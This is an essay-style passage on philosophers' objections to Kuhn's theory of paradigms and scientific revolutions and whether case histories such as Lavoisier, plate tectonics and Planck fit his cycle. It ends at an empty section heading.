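# Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions and the slowdown of science

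## Philosophers' objections and Kuhn's replies

The American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science alternates between long periods of settled work and rare upheavals. In the settled periods, which he called normal science, researchers share a framework, or paradigm, and solve puzzles within it without questioning it. Now and then they get a result that the paradigm leads them not to expect and that resists explanation within it, which Kuhn called an anomaly. If the most troublesome anomalies persist, researchers may lose confidence in the paradigm, and the field enters a crisis. In a scientific revolution, or paradigm shift, the community replaces its paradigm with another that is incompatible with it.

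Later writers added that a paradigm yields less and less as researchers use up its questions, and that yields recover when a new one arrives. Some use this idea to explain why science seems to be slowing down, in the sense that research productivity, meaning progress divided by the research effort spent on it, has fallen.

Social scientists and working researchers took to Kuhn's book quickly, but philosophers were more critical. The best-known confrontation took place on 13 July 1965 at Bedford College in London, with Karl Popper in the chair. Popper had argued since the 1930s that scientists should propose bold theories and then do their best to refute them. Kuhn's researchers, who spend careers inside a theory they never question, looked to him like bad scientists. Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos were due to give the other main papers but did not have them ready. John Watkins, Popper's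 colleague at the London School of Economics, hurriedly wrote a reply while parts of Kuhn's paper were still arriving from across the Atlantic. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave 1970) contains the papers, some later contributions and a closing reply that Kuhn finished in 1969.

### Twenty-one senses of "paradigm"

Margaret Masterman, an admirer of Kuhn, raised a lasting objection to his use of the word "paradigm". She compiled a subject index to his book, and her paper *The Nature of a Paradigm* (Masterman, 1970) reported at least twenty-one senses of the word. In different passages, a paradigm is a scientific achievement that everyone in a field recognises, a textbook, an analogy, a source of tools, something like a set of political institutions, and an anomalous pack of cards. The ambiguity matters because Kuhn claimed that one paradigm at a time governs a mature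 field and that a revolution replaces it. If the word's meaning shifts, a defender can rescue that claim from any counterexample by switching senses.

Masterman sorted the senses of "paradigm" into three groups: a general view of the world, a set of shared habits, and a concrete device or worked example used to solve puzzles. She thought the concrete device was the basic one, because nobody can solve a puzzle with a world-view, and because a new field usually has a trick that works long before it has a theory. Her example was the genetic code, where biologists applied a picture of language, with letters, words and punctuation, to the chemistry of the cell.

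Kuhn largely accepted the point. In his 1969 Postscript to the second edition, he separated two meanings of "paradigm". An "exemplar" was a concrete solved problem that shows scientists what a good solution looks like, and a "disciplinary matrix" was everything a community shares, including its theories, values, instruments and exemplars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he called the exemplar "the most novel and least understood aspect of this book". He remained uneasy about the wider sense, and Kindi points out in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that Kuhn later seemed to reject it as a mistake without explaining what was wrong with it.

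Splitting "paradigm" into exemplars and disciplinary matrices removes the ambiguity, but it does not settle how big a paradigm is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn allowed for revolutions in specialities of perhaps twenty-five people, which outsiders would take for ordinary progress. Counting every replaced exemplar as a revolution gives a great many revolutions, while counting only replaced matrices in the whole of physics gives a handful in four centuries. Anyone who claims that a field slows down between revolutions must first choose which changes to count, and Kuhn gives little help with that choice.

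### Whether normal science is dangerous, or even normal

In London, Kuhn argued that scientists constantly test their own guesses about how to fit a problem into accepted theory. When a guess fails, colleagues blame the scientist and keep the theory. Tests of the theory itself, such as the 1919 eclipse expedition that checked Einstein's general relativity, are rare. He also proposed that a field becomes a science when its members stop arguing about fundamentals.

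In his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Popper agreed that normal science exists and admitted that he had been only dimly aware of it before. But he disputed its worth and how common it was. He called the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", someone with a dogmatic education who has learned a technique without asking the reason for it, and he considered the spread of that attitude a danger to science and to civilisation.

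Karl Popper argued that a single theory dominates a field less often than Kuhn claimed. He thought Kuhn's pattern fitted astronomy fairly well, but not the theory of matter or biology since Darwin and Pasteur. Theories of matter as continuous, atomic theories and mixtures of the two have competed since antiquity, and he thought the debate among them had been fruitful throughout. Stephen Toulmin and, much later, the physicist Steven Weinberg also objected that the history of science does not fit Kuhn's cycle.

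Watkins made the same case less tactfully. He said that a normal scientist who trusts the paradigm to guarantee a solution is like a theologian who reconciles two Biblical passages, sure in advance that scripture contains no contradiction. He also pointed out that Kuhn gave no independent way to tell when a paradigm is in trouble. Kuhn held that every paradigm always has anomalies, so a crisis must begin when their number or weight passes some critical level. Nobody knows that level, so one can only conclude afterwards that the anomalies must have passed it.

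Watkins argued that Kuhn's theory wrongly implies that new paradigms are invented suddenly. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm has a monopoly on a scientist's thinking, the new paradigm replaces the old one without a gap, and the two contradict each other. A scientist must therefore switch suddenly, since nobody can hold both or neither. The first person to switch cannot get the new paradigm from anyone else, so they must invent it as they switch, and the invention must be sudden too. But Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation had a long ancestry, which the historian Pierre Duhem traced back through Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle. Watkins therefore rejected the assumptions of a monopoly and of no gap between paradigms. He concluded that heretical thinking goes on for years while the old paradigm still rules, and that the scientific community is less closed than Kuhn supposed.

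Kuhn defended normal science by arguing that criticism is effective only against a settled background. Normal research shows scientists where and how to test a theory. Without shared expectations about what an instrument should read, they cannot tell an important failure from a botched experiment. Kuhn used astrology as an example. Many of the astrologers' predictions failed, and failed openly, but astrologers had no puzzles, meaning definite problems whose solutions would improve the next forecast. He concluded that failed predictions and criticism are not enough to make a field a science. Feyerabend wanted scientists to always keep many rival theories in play, which Kuhn thought impractical because successful frameworks are so hard to build.

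Watkins's derivation also has a weak premise. Kuhn had written that the new paradigm, "or a sufficient hint to permit later articulation", comes all at once, and a hint can come suddenly even if the theory takes twenty years. He also came to hold that members of one community apply their common standards differently. If so, a paradigm can dominate a field without having a monopoly on every member's thinking, and the derivation fails at the start. This saves Kuhn's cycle but makes normal periods less orderly than his book had described.

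Later philosophers have mostly tried to keep Kuhn's concept of normal science without the dogmatism. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, argues that Kuhn's text never made normal science dogmatic, and that scientists are committed to a paradigm because they have evidence for it. Mayo (1996) reinterprets normal science as a series of severe, reliable tests of low-level experimental hypotheses. This reading combines Kuhn's view that ordinary research is the mark of a science with Popper's view that testing is what matters. But it counts against Kuhn's account of revolutions, because well-tested low-level results give the two sides of a revolution common ground to argue from.

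The historian L. Pearce Williams told both camps in 1965 that they lacked the facts to say whether normal science is typical. Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity from the 1830s read like textbook puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. A count based on publications would classify his work as normal science even though it was revolutionary.

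In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend complained that social scientists were treating Kuhn's book as a recipe for turning a field into a science by reducing criticism and settling on a single theory. Kuhn did not recommend this, and he doubted that fields such as psychoanalysis were sciences.

### Whether the choice of a theory is arbitrary

The philosopher Dudley Shapere's 1964 review of Kuhn's book and Israel Scheffler's *Science and Subjectivity* (1967) charged that Kuhn made theory choice irrational, a criticism he faced for the rest of his life. On the view then standard, choosing rationally means following rules that hold whatever theory one favours. Kuhn held that standards of good science change along with paradigms, that observation is not neutral between them, and that no proof can compel a scientist to switch, so the switch seems to have no reason behind it. Scheffler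 also called Kuhn inconsistent, since other passages of Kuhn's book plainly describe scientists weighing reasons. Lakatos put the charge most rudely, writing that Kuhn's account made theory choice "a matter of mob psychology", a phrase Kuhn went on quoting for years. In *Reflections on my Critics*, Kuhn wrote that he was tempted to believe in two Thomas Kuhns, himself and the one who wrote the book his critics had read.

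Kuhn replied in full a few years later in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), where he listed five characteristics of a good theory and said that he had always taken them for granted.

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with observation.
- Consistency: it fits together internally and with other accepted theories.
- Scope: it reaches well beyond the facts it was built to explain.
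- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena or new relationships.

These work as values, which guide a choice without dictating it. Each is imprecise, and they often pull in different directions.

Kuhn's own example was the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the earth rests at the centre, and Copernicus's, in which it moves round the sun. The two were about equally accurate until Kepler revised Copernicus's system, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system agreed with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's system needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion, while Ptolemy's needed two.

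Suppose two astronomers in 1560 agree on all of that, and even on how to score the theories out of ten, and differ only in how much weight they give each value. The numbers are invented, but the first, second and fourth rows follow Kuhn's description.

| Value | Ptolemy | Copernicus | Weight for astronomer A | Weight for astronomer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Consistency | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
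| Scope | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplicity | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Fruitfulness | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives Astronomer A totals of 63 for Ptolemy and 49 for Copernicus, and Astronomer B totals of 51 and 61. Neither has made a mistake or used a value beyond Kuhn's five.

They could also disagree over what a value means. If B takes simplicity to mean less work in calculating where Mars will be on a given night, Copernicus has no advantage in simplicity. His score for it drops to 4, and his lead shrinks to one point, 52 to 51.

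The example also shows that this is far from mob rule. A theory that scores worse on all five values loses whatever the weights. Evidence can also lead astronomers with different weights to the same choice. If Kepler raises Copernicus's accuracy to 9, and a new physics in which the earth can move raises his consistency to 8, astronomer A gives Copernicus 78 and astronomer B gives him 75. Ptolemy's scores stay the same, so both astronomers now prefer Copernicus. Kuhn also thought the early disagreement was useful, because if nobody had preferred Copernicus's system before it was more accurate, nobody would have done the work that made it so.

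The philosopher Samir Okasha later criticized Kuhn's reply by treating each value as a voter who ranks the competing theories, and applying Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. With three or more theories, no method that meets a few mild conditions can combine the separate rankings into one overall ranking, unless a single value always decides the result. The values would then not even guide the choice. Marcoci and Nguyen argue in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* that the problem disappears once we take seriously the subjective part that Kuhn gave to each scientist's judgement. The table above avoids the theorem in a different way, by using scores, which carry more information than rankings, though it is unclear whether anyone can really score simplicity out of ten.

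The other criticism concerns the word "values". Norton observes in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that people are free to choose their values and may agree to differ, so the label makes agreement with the evidence sound optional. This seems a fair complaint about the label, but Kuhn did not think accuracy was optional. He held that an enterprise with different values might be worthwhile but would not be science.

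### Translation and reference

Kuhn called successive paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. Part of his claim was about language. "Mass" in Newton's physics and "mass" in Einstein's are different concepts, and neither translates into the other. Watkins objected that if two theories belong to separate languages, as Genesis and geology may be said to, they cannot contradict each other, so there is no need to choose between them. Popper objected that people can learn even very different languages, as the many Chinese people who speak excellent English have done.

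Donald Davidson turned this kind of doubt into a general argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that to credit people with a conceptual scheme, we have to recognise that they are speaking a language and holding some sentences true. But we can understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it into our own words. So we could have no grounds for calling something wholly untranslatable a conceptual scheme.

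Davidson argued that partial failure of translation can't establish a difference in concepts either. An interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most things to translate them at all, and can then attribute any remaining oddity to different beliefs as easily as to different concepts. Kuhn's own histories also counted against him, because they explain in plain modern English what the older scientists were thinking.

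In the 1980s, Kuhn answered by distinguishing between translating a language and learning it. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance that they thought escaped from burning bodies. A historian can learn to use the word as they did, and can teach readers to do the same, without finding a modern phrase that can replace it in every sentence. Popper's example of Chinese speakers of English shows that people can learn a second language, which Kuhn never denied. Kuhn also narrowed his claim, saying that only a small group of connected terms changes in a revolution. Rival astronomers still share the rest of the language, so they can state conflicting predictions about where Mars will be. This answers Watkins's objection but not all of Davidson's, since one can still ask why a word that takes a paragraph to explain should count as untranslatable.

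Other critics accepted that meanings change but denied that this prevents theories from being compared. A word's reference is the thing it picks out, as opposed to the description people associate with it. Scheffler argued that a word can change its meaning from one theory to another and keep its reference. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam later argued that many scientific words need no description to refer. Speakers in 1700 did not know that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, but their word referred to the stuff in rivers and cups, which is the same stuff chemists study now. If "mass" similarly refers to a quantity that Newtonians measured whenever they used a balance, then Newton and Einstein were describing the same quantity, and it makes sense to ask who described it better.

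This shows that reference can survive a revolution, but not that it always does. "Phlogiston", which refers to nothing, needs further treatment. Kuhn's deeper reservation was that judging Einstein to be closer to the truth would require standing outside every period of science, which nobody can do. Realists reply that a method can be reliable without anyone certifying it from outside. The two sides disagree about what knowledge requires, and the history of physics is unlikely to settle that.

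In his later work Kuhn attributed incommensurability to differences in classification. Each science has a vocabulary that sorts its subject into kinds, and he held that the kinds in one scheme may be nested or separate but may not partly overlap. For Ptolemy, for example, the planets were Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the sun and the moon. For Copernicus they were the first five and the earth. The two groups share five members, and neither contains the other, so no single scheme of kinds can include both. A speaker can list the members of both groups but, on Kuhn's view, cannot keep using both senses of "planet" as names of natural kinds, each with its own expectations about what the next member will be like.

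Kuhn was still working on this when he died in 1996. *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022) contains lectures he gave in London in 1987 and the draft of an unfinished book, *The Plurality of Worlds*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the papers draw on developmental psychology to argue that infants can track objects and recognise kinds before they speak, and that language, and later science, reorganises those abilities.

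In these papers, Kuhn also applies incommensurability to neighbouring specialities at the same time, as well as to successive theories in one field. Their vocabularies cannot merge because they classify overlapping subject matter differently. On this view, science develops much as species branch, into more and narrower fields that are each better at solving their own puzzles. The dramatic revolutions of his earlier account are much less prominent.

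### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that scientists hold on to theories despite anomalies, and with Popper that there must be a standard for judging whether they are right to do so. He appraised research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions. The scientists in the programme have decided not to give up these assumptions, so when a prediction fails they alter the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses around the core. If a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for an unseen body or a faulty measurement. The programme also includes a rough plan for developing the belt, which determines what people work on next more than anomalies do.

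A programme is progressive while changes to the belt lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions prove correct. It is degenerating when the changes only accommodate known facts. After Newton, followers of Descartes kept describing gravity as the effect of hidden machinery, and Lakatos dismissed this as merely linguistic because it added no knowledge of the world. In his view, no number of anomalies brings a programme down unless a better one is available.

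Lakatos's favourite example is William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements contradicted him from the start. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and worked on better methods of chemical purification, with considerable success. Some people lost patience, including the chemist Jean Stas, who declared in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that a chemically pure element can be a mixture of atoms of different weights, which explained the discrepancies. Prout's programme had faced anomalies for a century, but Lakatos judged it progressive for much of that time.

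This is why "degenerating" comes closer to the idea of falling returns than anything in Kuhn. Kuhn's warning signs are anomalies and a loss of confidence. He expects solved puzzles to keep accumulating in normal periods, and nothing in his account makes each one harder to solve than the last. He comes closest when he observes that the theories of a paradigm in crisis grow complicated faster than they grow accurate. Lakatos looks at output. He wrote of programmes that become exhausted or reach a "saturation point", and of scientists who leave for others that offer "cheaper successes". Masterman similarly held that a paradigm is at heart an analogy, that every analogy breaks down if pushed far enough, and that diminishing returns are a mild form of this breakdown.

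Lakatos did not divide by effort, however, and research productivity does. The difference is easy to see with a little arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of new predictions that a programme gets right in a decade, *M* the number of changes its members make to the belt, and *E* the researcher-years they spend. Then

*N/E* = (*N/M*) × (*M/E*).

Suppose 1,000 researcher-years once produced 50 changes and 10 confirmed predictions, and the same effort later produces only one confirmed prediction, a tenfold fall in yield. If it still produces 50 changes, the programme is degenerating in Lakatos's sense, because the changes now rarely lead to confirmed predictions. If it produces only 5 changes, one in five still leads to a confirmed prediction, as before. The ideas are as good as ever, but each change takes more work, perhaps because instruments have become more expensive. A new framework might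 solve the first problem, but it is not obvious why it would solve the second.

Lakatos's account is also a problem for the view that fields recover only through revolutions. He thought that a shift in a programme's working plan could get it moving again with the hard core intact, and he counted the rescue of Prout's idea as such a shift, prompted by work in a distant field. He set no time limit for recovery, so a chemist in 1860 deciding whether to give up on whole-number weights would have learned from him only that the programme might recover.

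### Which objections bear on the cycle

Popper's and Watkins's objections challenge the alternation of normal and revolutionary science. If several frameworks usually compete in one field, there is no single paradigm to exhaust, and a decline in one framework may show up only as researchers moving to another. Masterman's objection also affects the alternation, because a cycle is hard to test if nobody can identify its turning points. Lakatos keeps the rise and fall but links recovery less closely to revolution.

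The charge of irrationalism concerns justification, and the idea that a new paradigm restores a field's productivity also depends on whether the charge is true. If scientists changed paradigms for no good reason, there would be no reason to expect the new one to yield more. But scientists do care about fruitfulness, as Kuhn said, and this gives some reason to expect that it will.

The objections of Davidson, Kripke and Putnam do not undermine Kuhn's cycle. One can believe that "mass" has meant the same quantity since Newton, and that physics has been getting closer to the truth all along, and still believe that physicists work for long stretches in one framework with shrinking results. Their arguments do matter for comparing research productivity before and after a revolution, which requires a unit that applies to both periods. A strong enough form of incommensurability would rule out such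 a unit, but Kuhn did not go that far. His impression was that scientists seldom accept a new theory unless it solves nearly all the numerical puzzles that the old one solved, but that they are sometimes willing to give up explanations. Counts of successful quantitative predictions should therefore be fairly comparable before and after a revolution, while counts of things explained may not be.

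## Does the history of science fit the pattern?

L. Pearce Williams complained in 1965 that nobody had the facts to say whether normal science is typical, and twenty years later that was still true. Philosophers drew their historical examples from the same handful of famous revolutions, often relied on second-hand histories, and seldom asked whether a rival theory fitted a case better. The most systematic attempt to improve on this began with *Scientific Change* (1986), by Larry Laudan, who had a competing theory of his own, and colleagues.

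### Turning theories of science into testable claims

Laudan and colleagues chose to test single claims rather than whole theories, because some episode will contradict part of any large theory of science, and it is then hard to tell which part is wrong. They broke the books of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend, Laudan and a few others into claims about what scientists do, and turned advice about how science should proceed into statements about how it does proceed. They also replaced each author's own terms with shared ones, so that Kuhn's paradigms, Lakatos's programmes and Laudan's "research traditions" all became "guiding assumptions". Three of the disagreements bear directly on Kuhn's cycle.

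| Question | Claim taken from Kuhn | Claim taken from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| When do new guiding assumptions appear? | Only after scientists have begun to doubt the old ones | Scientists explore them seriously long before they overcome the old ones |
| How many sets compete in a field? | Usually one, with rivalry as the exception | Usually several |
| How do they change? | Abruptly and totally | Piece by piece |

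When a text could be read in several ways, the group listed every reading, so the same author sometimes appears with conflicting claims. For example, Kuhn says that new assumptions appear only once the old ones are in doubt, but also that people suggest them long before that and others ignore them.

Donovan and Laudan's *Scrutinizing Science* (1988) followed with sixteen historical studies. Three are on seventeenth-century mechanics, five on chemistry, two on geology and six on physics since 1800. Some cover failures, such as the theory that the earth is expanding and polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated water.

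In the opening chapter, Donovan and the two Laudans reported that broad frameworks exist and matter in the physical sciences. They found no support for Lakatos's emphasis on novel predictions, or for the widespread view that anomalies matter little to scientists. The result is mixed for Kuhn. It supports his claim that paradigms exist, but if anomalies trouble scientists all along, it is harder to distinguish a long period when scientists set them aside from a crisis when they suddenly matter.

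In the chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century, the new theory seems to have produced the crisis that Kuhn expected to come before it. Most chemists believed that burning bodies release phlogiston, but Antoine Lavoisier argued that they combine with part of the air. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, which relies here on the historian Carleton Perrin, Lavoisier avoided open conflict with the chemists of the Paris Academy for six years. News of the composition of water in 1783 allowed him to complete his theory, and in 1785 he declared phlogiston imaginary. A general sense of crisis among French chemists came after that attack. Lavoisier had doubted phlogiston for years, so one can save Kuhn's order by counting these private doubts as the crisis, but Kuhn meant a widespread loss of confidence.

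### DNA, moving continents and Planck

James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. The molecule has two strands, and each chemical base on one strand pairs with only one kind of base on the other, so a cell can copy its genes by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. By 1966 biologists had used this picture to work out the genetic code. Genetics had not been in crisis beforehand, and geneticists kept Mendel's laws and their maps of chromosomes.

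The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kuhn treats the structure of DNA as a discovery that came out of normal science and transformed biology by opening up new research, with no older framework to overthrow. Many biologists had expected genes to be made of protein, but that was a guess about which molecule carries heredity, and experiments in 1944 and 1952 had already weakened it. A defender of Kuhn therefore can't easily count it as an overthrown framework. A defender could instead classify the double helix as normal science, which keeps Kuhn's definitions intact. But then one of the great revivals of twentieth-century biology happened without a revolution, which is a problem for anyone who thinks fields revive only through revolutions.

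Plate tectonics looks more like a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for half a century. Then ships towing magnetometers found stripes of alternating magnetism in the ocean floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained that the stripes form when molten rock rises at a mid-ocean ridge and, as it cools, records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. The sea floor carries the older rock away on both sides, so a stripe's age and distance from the ridge give the floor's speed. If rock that recorded a reversal 780,000 years ago now lies 15.6 kilometres from the ridge, that side of the floor has moved two centimetres a year.

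Geologists then converted within a few years, and by 1968 the geophysicist Tuzo Wilson was writing of a "current scientific revolution". But the historian Henry Frankel argued in 1978 that it was not a Kuhnian one. Geologists in the 1950s did not think that their field was failing. They also did not share one paradigm about the globe. Some held that continents and oceans had always been where they are, others that mountains are wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking earth, and a minority sided with Wegener. One could say instead that geology had no paradigm until the 1960s and that plate tectonics was its first. In that case, a century and a half of productive mapping and dating of rocks counts as immature science, and the episode doesn't show what happens when a paradigm fails.

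The strangest test case is Kuhn's own. *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity, 1894–1912* (1978) is his history of how Max Planck and others brought the quantum into physics, and it does without the word "paradigm". In 1900 Planck derived a formula for the radiation inside a hot cavity. He imagined *N* resonators, simple vibrating charges, sharing an energy made up of *P* equal elements, and counted the ways of sharing it:

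*W* = (*N* + *P* − 1)! / [(*N* − 1)! *P*!]

Three energy elements can be divided between two resonators in four ways: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 0. Textbooks take this to mean that a resonator can hold only whole numbers of elements, which breaks with classical physics. Kuhn argued that Planck divided energy into cells only to count, as Ludwig Boltzmann had, and that a resonator could have any energy within its cell. Both readings give the same formula. In Kuhn's account, Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest were the first to see, in 1905 and 1906, that the derivation required a real discontinuity, and Planck accepted it some years later.

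Historians still disagree about Kuhn's account of Planck. Galison, in *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*, called Kuhn's book on Planck a major and already controversial reassessment, and Darrigol, in *The Historians' Disagreements over the Meaning of Planck's Quantum*, traces two decades of argument to it. The physicist Steven Weinberg, a critic of Kuhn's philosophy, wrote in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen* (1998) that the book had convinced him he had misread Planck by reading him through modern textbooks.

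Reviewers asked what had happened to Kuhn's cycle, and the journal *Isis* headed its symposium on the book "Paradigm Lost?", as Staley recalls in *Reading Black-Body Theory*. Much of the cycle does seem to be missing. Planck was not responding to a crisis of classical physics, and the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the absurd result that classical theory gives for high frequencies, got its name only in 1911. But the book also shows Planck, a conservative physicist, solving a puzzle by accepted methods and producing an equation whose meaning later changed, which is close to Kuhn's earlier account of normal science. Kuhn used the episode as an example of a revolution in a 1981 lecture. Potters, in *Opening up HPS-debates*, argues that most critics wrongly took a paradigm to be a theory, and that the book fits Kuhn's account well if a paradigm is a way of practising physics. That may be right, but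 the book is a weak test of the account if it fits only under one chosen sense of "paradigm".

### Change in smaller pieces

Three rival accounts are meant to fit such cases better than Kuhn's does. Stephen Toulmin, in his paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, compared Kuhn's revolutions to the catastrophes of early geology. Georges Cuvier had explained breaks in the fossil record by sudden upheavals. As geologists found more of these upheavals, many of them small, the distinction between a catastrophe and ordinary change stopped being useful. Toulmin expected the same to happen with revolutions, since scientists revise their concepts all the time, mostly in small steps. Kuhn could reply that revising one puzzle solution is different from revising a paradigm, but he allowed for revolutions among twenty-five specialists, which brings him quite close to Toulmin.

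Laudan's own account, in *Science and Values* (1984), separates a science's theories, methods and aims. Scientists can hold two of these steady and use them to criticise the third. In the early eighteenth century, for example, many followers of Newton held that science should only generalise from observation. Then successful theories appeared that relied on invisible fluids and particles. Researchers kept the theories and gradually changed the method, accepting that claims about unobservable things could be judged by their observable consequences. Later they also gave up certainty as an aim. Someone who compares 1700 with 1850 finds all three changed and may infer a single conversion that never took place. Laudan proposed, as a claim to be tested, that scientists describe their recent revolutions as wholesale conversions when the changes were in fact piecemeal.

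Peter Galison, in *Image and Logic* (1997), divides physics into theory, experiment and instruments, each with its own traditions and its own breaks. He compares them to courses of bricks in a wall, which is strong because the joints in one course do not line up with those above and below. Physicists used the cloud chamber, a 1911 instrument that makes particle tracks visible, both before and after quantum mechanics arrived in 1925 and 1926. The bubble chamber changed experimental practice in the 1950s without any comparable break in theory. On this view, when theorists change their minds, experimenters can keep working and still talk to them.

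Of the three accounts, Galison's fits plate tectonics best, because scientists began using new instruments at sea well after the main idea appeared and a few years before most geologists accepted it. Laudan's account explains why physicists were slow to convert after 1900. Neither account gives much reason to expect a whole field to decline and recover all at once. If theory stagnates while instruments improve, experimenters may have their best decade during what Kuhn would call a crisis.

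### Whether physicists discarded Newton

Weinberg objected to the idea that revolutions discard what came before. Physicists still teach and use Newton's mechanics and James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. In his view, a theory's equations and an understanding of where they apply last. He called these the "hard" part of the theory. The "soft" part, the picture of reality that explains why the equations work, may change completely. He had seen no sign of incommensurability in forty years of work on elementary particles, which included several upheavals.

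The mathematics supports him on the equations. For an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v*, Einstein's theory gives a kinetic energy of

½*mv*² × (1 + ¾*v*²/*c*² + …),

where *c* is the speed of light. Newton's formula is the part in front of the bracket. For an airliner at 250 metres a second the correction is about one part in two trillion.

Kuhn answered that the Newtonian mechanics physicists use now is a different theory, because they know it is approximate. Weinberg compared this to saying that a steak is not the one you bought because you now know it is stringy. The philosopher Alex Levine defended Kuhn in a 1999 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, arguing that if a theory claims to describe its phenomena completely, calling it approximate admits that it is, strictly speaking, false. Navigators still use a theory that few of them believe, calculating as if the stars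 sat on a sphere turning around a fixed earth.

Weinberg replied that a claim about an approximation can be exactly true. The error in Maxwell's equations becomes as small as one likes for fields that are weak enough and change slowly enough, and no later discovery will change that. He added that astronomers and physicists such as Simon Newcomb and Oliver Heaviside had suspected that small corrections were needed before Einstein supplied them.

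Weinberg seems to have the stronger argument about the equations, and Kuhn had already granted that new theories keep nearly all the old numerical successes. Levine's example of the navigators does show that people can keep using a calculation after rejecting the picture behind it, which is roughly Weinberg's distinction between the hard and soft parts of a theory. But Weinberg's evidence comes from physics after Newton, and he accepted that the change from Aristotle's physics to Newton's was a break of the kind Kuhn described. For modern physics, his argument implies that a revolution adds to existing results instead of starting over.

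### What sixteen cases can establish

Case studies can refute claims that contain "only" or "always". If chemists lost confidence in phlogiston after Lavoisier's attack, it is not true that a new framework appears only after a general crisis. But case studies are much worse at showing how often something happens. Going by their titles, just three of the sixteen chapters in *Scrutinizing Science* are about shifts in guiding assumptions: the chemical revolution, molecular geometry in nineteenth-century France, and Planck. Even if these three had been picked at random and all fitted Kuhn perfectly, a pattern that holds in only 37 per cent of revolutions would produce that result about one time in twenty. A pattern that fails in one revolution in six would produce sixteen successes out of sixteen about as often.

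The sixteen cases were not picked at random. Investigators choose episodes that left good records and that people already regard as important, so they rarely study quiet changes and abandoned frameworks. All sixteen cases come from the physical sciences, where Kuhn found most of his own examples. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, asks whether that choice shaped the conclusions, and notes that the editors had found more confusion about the units of change in studies of biology. A single author also wrote up each case and judged whether, for example, a chemist in 1786 had "accepted" a theory.

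Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, liked the idea of testing but doubted the value of confirming or refuting many separate claims. His concern partly applies to Kuhn, whose theory is mainly about how the stages connect. But without tests of separate claims we would have only impressions, and Laudan and colleagues rightly observed that earlier case studies mostly applied a favourite theory to an episode without testing it.

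Historical accounts are not neutral data either. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that when no philosophy of science can make sense of an episode, the fault may lie in the standard history. From 1962, Kuhn and his collaborators interviewed the surviving founders of quantum physics, which gave him an unusual chance to gather evidence. The historian Anke te Heesen suggests that he wanted to test his book, but Potters finds little evidence for this and thinks he mainly wanted to preserve as much historical material as possible.

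### When did the revolution happen?

To explain a slowdown in science by the age of its paradigms, one has to say when each paradigm began, and historians disagree about that even for the best-known episodes. Holmes (1995) remarked that after two centuries of accounts, scholars still disagreed about the nature, scope and meaning of the chemical revolution, which nearly everyone accepts as a revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Bowler and Iwan Morus question whether almost any of the major developments covered in their history of modern science was a revolution at all.

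| Episode | Early date | Late date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1772, Lavoisier's first notes on combustion | 1789, his textbook | 17 |
| Quantum theory | 1900, Planck's formula | 1926, quantum mechanics | 26 |
| Plate tectonics | 1912, Wegener's proposal | 1968, the theory of rigid plates | 56 |
| DNA | 1944, evidence that genes are DNA | 1966, the genetic code | 22 |

Some of these dates are better than others, and few people would date plate tectonics from 1912. But the gaps are large compared with the periods in question. Paradigm exhaustion is the hypothesis that results per unit of effort fall as a paradigm's questions run out. If they fall by 3 per cent a year, a physicist in 1935 who dates the quantum paradigm from 1900 should expect about 34 per cent of the original yield, while one who dates it from 1926 should expect 76 per cent.

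Averaging over many fields does not remove the trouble. If errors in dating are unrelated to a paradigm's true age, a simple regression of yield on measured age shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

Var(age) / [Var(age) + Var(error)].

If the true ages of paradigms and the errors in dating them both have a standard deviation of fifteen years, a real effect of age will look half as large as it is. A study that finds no link between a paradigm's age and its yield may therefore have missed one.

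Historians tend to notice a revolution because a burst of new results followed it, as with DNA. If revolutions are dated by such bursts, a finding that research productivity rises after them only reflects how they were dated. A fair test would date revolutions by something other than output, such as the year most textbooks adopted the new theory, and check whether the result holds when each date is moved by ten or twenty years.

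## How scientists react to anomalies and new theories

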